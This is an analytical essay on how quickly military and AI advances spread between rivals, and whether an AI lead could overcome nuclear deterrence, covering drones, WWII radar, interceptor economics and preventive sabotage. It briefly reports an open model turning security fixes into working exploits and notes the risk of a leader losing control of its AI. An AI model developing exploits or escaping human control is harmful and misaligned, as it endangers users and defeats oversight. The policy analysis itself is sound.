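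Kyiv Independent's *Russia copying Kyiv's drone technology* reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's army chief, described Russian copying as part of a direct technological race. In razomua.media's *Russia Copies SBU Structure of AFU and Recruits Army of Drone Operators*, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, estimates that Russia could have its own equivalent of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, working along the front within a year. Brovdi has reason to sound the alarm, though, and satellites are much harder to make than drones.

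### Allies and experienced people

An ally can shorten the lag by handing over the design. About two months after Iranian-made Shaheds appeared in Ukraine, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal to produce them in Russia, according to CSIS. By 2023 Russia had set up factories with a target of 6,000 drones a year. Iran had itself copied the drone's engine from a German one.

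Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a working knowledge exchange network among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with battlefield-tested AI abilities already spreading. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, warn that NATO could lose its technological lead because others are systematically collecting battlefield data to train Russian and Chinese AI models. Ruzic thinks China is combining Western technical depth with Russian speed, but infers this from exercises, published doctrine and industrial policy because Chinese military procurement is opaque. There is good reason to believe that the four countries share lessons, but it is much less clear how long a lesson takes to get from Russian troops at the front to Chinese manufacturers.

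Ukraine's allies learn from the war as well. Since July 2025, the Test in Ukraine programme has let Western manufacturers try their equipment in combat. NATO engineers also receive the record of how Patriot missiles have performed against Russian Kinzhals.

Much of what spreads through these channels is practical skill, which people can carry across borders. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. Later reports alleged that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. The attacks had started growing before those reports, so training in Ukraine cannot explain the whole rise. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that what has spread so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge".

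### How far behind are the open AI models?

AI methods may spread faster than weapons. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute argues that rivals once needed years or decades to reproduce a military breakthrough, and that in AI they need months or even weeks. He attributes this to "idea fluidity", because researchers publish their methods and move between countries, and companies release models that anyone can download. The physics of the atomic bomb also spread, but only nine countries have built one, because a government can keep enriched uranium from its rivals. Dotterrer thinks computer chips will be much harder for governments to restrict, since companies sell them all over the world.

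His examples come from civilian industry. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 drew on Western techniques and rivalled the best American systems. Other Chinese laboratories built on DeepSeek's work within months.

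Dotterrer puts the best open-weight models three months behind the leading models. The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so an army can download it. His figure matches Epoch AI's estimate from October 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January. The gap in ability was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

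The lag is longer for some skills that matter to armies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cyber work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the closed models. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. That test may be a better guide than the overall index for someone designing a drone that has to recognise things.

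A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 had scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model by then scored 60. *How far behind are open models* measures the lag on individual benchmarks and includes a case of about ten months. These comparisons all use released models, so the open models are probably further behind whatever the leading laboratories use internally.

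Still, an army with enough computers to run the best open-weight model doesn't have to be much further behind in AI itself than that model is. By this measure, its AI software could be less than a year behind the best public systems, even if it invented none of it. Its country may also have better closed models.

### Why some weapons are so hard to copy

The best-known case against easy copying comes from Andrea and Mauro Gilli. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves time or money. They are responding to what they describe as a general assumption among international relations scholars, that rising powers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research without paying for it.

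*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* compares two rivalries. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, which had made earlier battleships obsolete. A century later, China was still struggling to match American stealth fighters, although it had far better communications and could use cyber-espionage. The paper concludes that the complexity of modern weapons has offset the help that globalisation gives to imitators. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who wrote it, apply the same argument to industrial spying and reverse engineering in an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019).

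A stolen drawing leaves out most of what the original engineers learned from their mistakes. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis explain that tiny imperfections can make an advanced aircraft fail or leave it vulnerable to countermeasures, and that finding them takes years of testing. A copier with every blueprint still has to do most of that testing.

None of this applies very well to a $500 drone. If a copied FPV drone fails one time in five, the army can send another, but no air force would accept a fighter that failed that often. The Gillis' argument and the claim about weeks are therefore compatible, because the first describes weapons that are hard to copy and the second describes weapons that are easy to copy. AI may be making drones harder to copy. Anyone can buy the airframe, but a drone that recognises camouflaged vehicles also depends on labelled combat video and on the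 engineers who retrain its model, and an enemy can't get either from a crashed drone.

Ukraine's unshared combat data gives it an advantage over a country at peace, which cannot film thousands of attacks under jamming. The advantage over Russia is smaller because Russian drones film the same war from the other side. Russian data shows Ukrainian vehicles and Russian failures, which is mostly what Russian engineers need.

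Computing power also limits how quickly the side that is behind can catch up. According to Dotterrer, the United States has over 4,000 data centres to China's roughly 400, and its largest AI companies spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but that limit depends on a policy Washington has already loosened once. In December 2025 the White House allowed NVIDIA to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters of AI chips mainly used that generation. China also has more than twice as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States.

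Chips matter less for the drone itself, as the smuggled modules in the Lancet show. Skilled people may be harder to find. Dotterrer describes people who can adapt a general model to a particular military problem as the part of AI that does not spread through publication. The Gillis make a similar point about fighter aircraft. Dotterrer also complains that the US Army trains such officers and then passes them over for promotion.

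### The radar Germany had already captured

A side can already have the solution to a problem without recognizing it, as the German navy did in 1943 when it needed a countermeasure to a new Allied radar.

German submarines based in France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, surfacing on the way to recharge their batteries. British aircraft used radar to hunt them there. Brian McCue's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (1990) dates each side's moves. The first German response was quick. In spring 1942 the Germans took a radar set from a bomber that had crashed in Tunisia, and soon realised that aircraft were using this type, with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, against submarines. They adapted an existing French receiver, Metox, to warn crews of the radar in time to dive. The first receivers were in use in July according to McCue's table, but in September according to his text.

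In February 1943 the British began fitting patrol aircraft with radar that used a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which the German Metox receiver could not detect. Germany obtained a similar set almost at once, because a British bomber carrying one crashed near Rotterdam on 3 February. Bauer (2004), in *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945*, reports that the German air ministry had closed its centimetre-wave laboratories the previous November and had declared the decision irrevocable less than three weeks before the crash. The ministry reversed the decision, and a working group met on 22 February to study the set and design a receiver for its signals.

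The captured set had come from an aircraft that did not hunt submarines, and the Germans did not connect it with their losses at sea until September. The captain of U-156 had guessed correctly much earlier. On 7 March he reported "a new kind of radar" and called Metox useless. His message appears in *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by OP-20-G, the US Navy codebreaking group that was reading German naval radio traffic.

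The navy's experts tried other explanations first. They suspected that the radar's signals had become inaudible, so they gave Metox a visual indicator. Some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean happened to be using such signals, and the indicator's success there seems to have persuaded the experts for a couple of months that they had solved the problem. Then crews reported a dull red glow from attacking aircraft, and the navy spent much of the summer on infra-red detectors and special paint. The British heard about the infra-red theory and planted false evidence for it. According to McCue, the paint made the submarines easier to detect by radar.

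In August the Germans blamed Metox itself. It did give off radio waves, and a British prisoner said that aircraft could home in on them from enormous distances. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the navy, ordered his submarines to stop using Metox. OP-20-G reports that the Allies had considered homing in on these waves and given up the idea as impractical.

In May the German navy tried a receiver called Naxos that could in principle pick up centimetric signals, but it was too insensitive to detect any, and the Germans took this as evidence that nobody was using centimetric radar. An improved Naxos was marginally effective by October, eight months after the crash. OP-20-G considered its range almost useless until a better aerial arrived in February 1944, and McCue dates truly effective receivers to April.

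Diagnosis therefore took seven of the eight months needed to get a marginal receiver, and about half of the 12 to 14 months needed to get a good one. Diagnosis and work on the receiver were also hard to separate. Had the navy accepted the U-156 report in March, it would have known in May that Naxos was at fault. Even after the navy recognised the radar, it could not explain some of its losses. In a message to submarines that November, quoted in *November 1943*, it admitted that the enemy was using methods of location the Germans did not yet understand. One of these was Allied codebreaking, which no receiver could have revealed.

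McCue also measured the average effect of a new device on how well aircraft searched the bay. The side that introduced it gained an immediate advantage, which began to shift to the other side after six to eight weeks. The advantage then swung back and forth, less strongly each time, and neither side kept it permanently.

An AI system might have matched the attack reports with the captured set in days if the navy and the air force had put their information in the same place. But it would also have processed the reports of a red glow and the prisoner's story about Metox. If it ranked explanations by how many reports supported them, it too could have chosen infra-red.

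### Does AI help the copier as much as the leader?

The documented times range from weeks to years, and they cover both copying a device and countering one. The table includes the two radar receivers, which were countermeasures, because the Germans had to understand a captured device before they could counter it.

| What the follower needed | Main channel | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
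| Small-drone hardware | Captured equipment and commercial parts | Weeks, with no dated case | Defense.info |
| Shahed production | Ally | About two months to a deal | CSIS |
| Receiver for metre-wave radar, 1942 | Captured equipment | Roughly three to six months | McCue |
| AI at the level of a leading model | Published methods and open models | About four months overall, six or seven in cyber | Epoch AI |
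| Separate drone branch | Watching the enemy | Well over a year | razomua.media |
| Good receiver for centimetric radar, 1943–44 | Captured equipment | 12 to 14 months | OP-20-G; McCue |
| Stealth fighter | Spying and reverse engineering | China still behind in 2019 | Gilli and Gilli |

A follower can copy an improvement quickly when it is visible and consists of parts or code the follower can get. Copying takes longer when the improvement depends on precise manufacturing, on data the follower never sees, or on an institution changing its habits. Even an improvement that is easy to copy can take a long time if the follower misunderstands what makes it work.

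AI should shorten the lag most for software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The leader's own fix revealed the weakness to the follower. But Firefox's code is public, while an army encrypts its own, so this is closer to the best case for a follower than to the usual one.

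A side that copies hardware still has to go through the same slow testing, production and training as the side that invented it, but it avoids some of the failed designs. It may avoid more of them when AI makes it easy to work out the inventor's reasoning from a wreck, but there is little public evidence that armies are doing this yet.

If AI halves both the copying lag and the leader's cycle time, the leader stays the same number of improvements ahead. AI widens the gap only if it speeds up the leader's cycle more than the follower's copying. This is unlikely for a change to a radio's software, because open models are a few months behind the best ones. It is more likely for a recognition model that improves with every flight, because a better AI system does not give the follower the video from the leader's flights.

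## Could a development lead become decisive before the other side answers?

A development lead becomes decisive if it takes the leader past a threshold, such as being able to defeat the enemy's air defences or nuclear deterrent, and the leader can act before the enemy responds. A capability gap can widen for years without reaching such a threshold, but a small improvement may be enough if the leader is already close.

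During the Cold War, a wide American lead in tracking submarines never became decisive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez, in an interview recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, that the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the Americans never became good enough to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force at once, and anything less would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate.

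Nuclear deterrence rests on the ability to absorb an attack and still strike back, which strategists call a second strike. Suppose an enemy has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of finding each one in time. The chance of finding all ten is only 11 percent. If better sensors raise the figure for each submarine to 95 percent, the chance of finding them all rises to 60 percent. That still leaves a 40 percent chance of missing at least one submarine, which may carry as many as 200 warheads.

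*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome the deterrents too, which is much closer to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The gap between them can be large. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage on any matter that Moscow cares about enough to threaten nuclear escalation.

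Whether a lead becomes decisive depends as much on when the enemy notices it as on capability. Suppose the leader needs three years to build a defence that would stop the enemy's missiles, and the enemy needs eighteen months to build enough extra missiles to overcome it. If the enemy notices after one year, its missiles are ready six months before the defence is. If it notices after two years, the leader has an exploitation window of six months. Each side builds at the same speed in both cases, so the window exists only because the enemy noticed late.

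### Could a lead of months be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, contain the best-known argument that a short lead in AI could decide a war. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, which he uses to gauge the value of a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

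Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. By much the same arithmetic as Kokotajlo's, a lead of two or three years would then be worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace, which matches the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. A four-month lead would match it only if technology advanced 60 to 90 times as fast as it used to.

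Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months" assumes a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. He suggests that the first superhuman systems might be decisive on their own, for instance by disabling an enemy's armed forces through hacking. Such an attack would avoid most of the delays in production and training. He also describes millions of interceptors and billions of drones, but these need factories, and he allows years for them.

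The version that takes months therefore depends heavily on cyberattack, whose results are very hard to predict. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten the networks that control nuclear weapons. He adds that an attacker could not rehearse on the real networks, because a rehearsal might look like the start of a war. The defender would also have AI to help it find weaknesses. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry letters from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explains in the same interview.

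Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War is weak evidence about this threshold. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrents as well, by finding submarines and mobile launchers and by mass-producing missile defences. Later writers have examined both methods in more detail.

### Submarines in a decade of faster science

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, reaching the level once expected for 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines planned by the United States would not yet have made its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's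 service. The fifty-year figure is consistent with the submarine retiring around 2080.

The example is a thought experiment, and the paper avoids predicting dates. It is persuasive because submarines and sensors can develop on very different cycles. A navy has to design a hull for sensors it may face forty years later, and it cannot replace twelve submarines in the few years a sudden advance in sensing might allow.

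After a scientific advance, a country would still have to build many working sensors and spread them across the oceans. It would also need to do so well before the other side, because a detection method that both sides had would expose both fleets. Submarines might also become better at hiding. Winter-Levy mentions decoys and jamming, and notes that Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where they are easier to protect. He cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast would be a poor guide if sensing made a century of progress in a decade, but Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

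### Missiles against interceptors

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Govind Pimpale, 2026) lists six requirements for a disarming strike. The attacker would have to prevent the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them at scale costs too much, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

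Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralise each extra dollar of the other's weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors loses the spending contest. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. But in his example the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile.

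The comparison also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale's longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the success rate of each of America's 44 existing long-range interceptors at 55 percent. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, the defender must fire six to have a 99 percent chance of stopping one target.

| Fall in interceptor cost | Price of one interceptor | Cost to stop a $1 million missile with one | Cost to stop it with six |
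|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 million | $60 million |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Hundredfold | $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |

With a tenfold fall, the missile builder keeps a large advantage unless interceptors also become much more accurate. They might, since Pimpale notes that current interceptors use designs from the 1990s.

Even a tenfold fall in prices would be hard to achieve by automating intellectual labour. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the aerospace business consists of such labour. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, sales and similar work for another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all this work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, so prices would fall two- or threefold.

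The remainder includes welding, assembly, materials and bought-in parts. Pimpale expects savings there too, because suppliers also spend heavily on engineering. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. Construction offers less scope for savings. The silo for each American interceptor costs about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual labour.

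A cheaper interceptor changes the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost unless the enemy's missiles get cheaper by the same proportion. Pimpale assumes that the enemy's costs stay the same because the enemy lacks the AI. If the enemy's AI is only a few months behind, its missiles will probably get cheaper too, and if both prices fall tenfold, the ratio stays at ten to one.

In the longer article, Pimpale also estimates the cost of interceptors in orbit. Most of them would be in the wrong place when a missile took off, so he supposes that stopping one missile takes a constellation of 10,000. Stopping ten missiles launched from the same place, such as a submarine that survived the first strike, would take 100,000. If each interceptor costs $100,000 to build and the same to launch, the total is about $20 billion, a small part of an American defence budget of more than $800 billion a year.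 But the launch cost assumes future rockets that carry cargo for $100 a kilogram. At the current price of $1,600, the launches alone would cost $160 billion.

A superpower could afford this constellation, but countering each additional missile could cost it far more than the missile cost its enemy. By Pimpale's rule, ten more missiles in the same place would require another $20 billion of interceptors, or $2 billion per missile. Even if each missile cost $100 million, including its share of the submarine, the defender would spend twenty times as much as its enemy. AI might therefore allow a defender to stop a few surviving missiles without reversing the cost-exchange ratio, and the side behind could respond by ensuring that more of them survive.

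Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. The AI may arrive sooner than he expected. He predicted that in the early 2030s AI systems would complete software tasks lasting several days with an 80 percent success rate. METR reported in November 2026 that public models already succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Faster software does not speed up the building and launching of 100,000 interceptors to the same degree, because production and testing limit the pace, as they do for drone makers.

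### When a lead could be decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions under which superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It would have to bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. They argue that anyone who assumes both conditions should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous, but they do not argue that either condition will hold.

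If the gains are gradual, rivals can develop their own systems and keep rough parity. Katzke and Futerman accept that a leader might slowly pull away, but think it unlikely. Rivals would see where the race was heading and could spy or attack long before it ended, and gradual gains tend to spread across borders.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any single step in AI would be decisive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as able as the best people at every kind of mental work.) They number levels of AI capability and suggest that a leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If the leader reached a new level every three months, a 15-level gap would be a lead of almost four years, while a rival six months behind would be only two levels short.

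They add that military strength depends mainly on having important weapons in large numbers, and that robotics is progressing fairly slowly. The leader may also lose its lead, because AI companies cannot yet stop a capable state from stealing their models. Aschenbrenner shares this worry and so calls for much better security.

An intelligence explosion would weaken the argument about levels, because the leader might pass through many of them before its rival passed through one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, but reply that such rapid change also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. They do not consider any of their doubts conclusive.

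Most past weapons did not meet the first of Katzke and Futerman's conditions. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that long-range missiles and multiple warheads arrived slowly enough for each rival to protect its second strike. It imagines the United States with a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to attack before the Soviets could spread their forces. By the time it actually had such missiles in quantity, they were far less useful for a disarming strike because Soviet forces had also advanced.

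### What the side behind can do first

A state that expects to fall behind can act before the gap opens. Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one of which leads in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to rough parity, and the lagging country can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, attacking leaves the lagging country worse off than waiting. If AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse, so the lagging country has a stronger reason to attack early.

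Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacking the leader would do 30 units of harm to the side behind, and that being dominated by the leader would do it 100. If the attack is certain to stop the leader, it is worth making when the chance of domination is above 30 percent. If the attack has only an even chance of working, the chance of domination must be above 60 percent. The leader can therefore make an attack less likely by protecting its data centres or by persuading its rival that domination is unlikely.

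The simplest response for the side that is behind is to build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers. Many ways of protecting them need no advanced AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles, and Winter-Levy suggests launchers that drive faster. Missile defences also take years to build. The Trump administration estimates that its planned Golden Dome system will take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. A rival could add many warheads in that time.

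This gives a country more time to respond, which is more useful if it has its own AI. On that basis, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent. It predicts that Russia will be more vulnerable in the long run, despite its much larger arsenal, because Russia can barely compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or outgrow.

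States could also resort to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable any rival AI project that threatens to produce a strategic monopoly, and think fear of this could deter such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay AI but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If AI companies became good at resisting cyberattacks, states could threaten them only with missiles.

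States have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, although the rival's weapons would clearly matter a great deal. Katzke and Futerman nonetheless think a state might risk a limited strike on AI data centres or chip factories, believing it could avoid a wider war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

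The two sides could also agree to limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. Each accepted remaining vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike first. Pimpale doubts that a country with a growing lead in AI would sign something similar, because arms control has worked only when both sides faced similar burdens. He expects the leader to seek terms based on the position it hopes to hold in a few years. Those terms might look harsh to a rival only slightly behind, but he thinks the rival should accept them because later offers would be worse.

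Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think the leader also has a lot to lose. A race could bring war or an AI that nobody controls, and even success might give a few people at home unprecedented power. Both countries would then prefer restraint if each could verify that the other was complying. *Situational Awareness* argues instead that any such treaty would be unstable because either side could break it and reach superintelligence first. Both positions assume a very fast final stage. If progress were slow enough that a cheater would gain little before being caught, verification would be much easier.

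Some of these responses could start a war even if nobody crosses the threshold. Pimpale warns that governments that fear for their deterrents may allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching missiles at the first warning. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, whether or not the rival's new defences worked.

### How this differs from the drone war

Advances in drones in Ukraine have given each side only a short time to exploit them, and most of their effects have been local or partial. Russia's jet-powered drones did serious damage, but interception rates recovered within months, and Ukraine kept fighting throughout. An air defence that stops 80 percent of ordinary attack drones can keep a city working, but stopping 80 percent of nuclear warheads would not, so a disarming strike has to meet a far higher standard than anything either army has achieved with drones.

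Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia would need to reach only the lower of Hendrycks and colleagues' two thresholds to defeat it. Even so, no new drone has brought Russia close to that threshold. Ukraine could study the first jet-powered drones while Russia was still launching few of them, and it could fall back on fighters and missiles it already had. A decisive weapon would have to arrive in large numbers before the defender had learned much about it. It would also have to work across the whole country, against an enemy with no adequate substitute for the defences that had failed.

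The attacker would also lack the constant practice that drone crews get. Winter-Levy points out that nobody can test a strike against every submarine and launcher at once, so a disarming strike would have to work the first time. AI could provide better simulations, but the people who built them would be guessing about defences that the enemy had reason to hide. The leading side might have the necessary weapons for months without trusting them enough to attack, while its rival used those months to respond.
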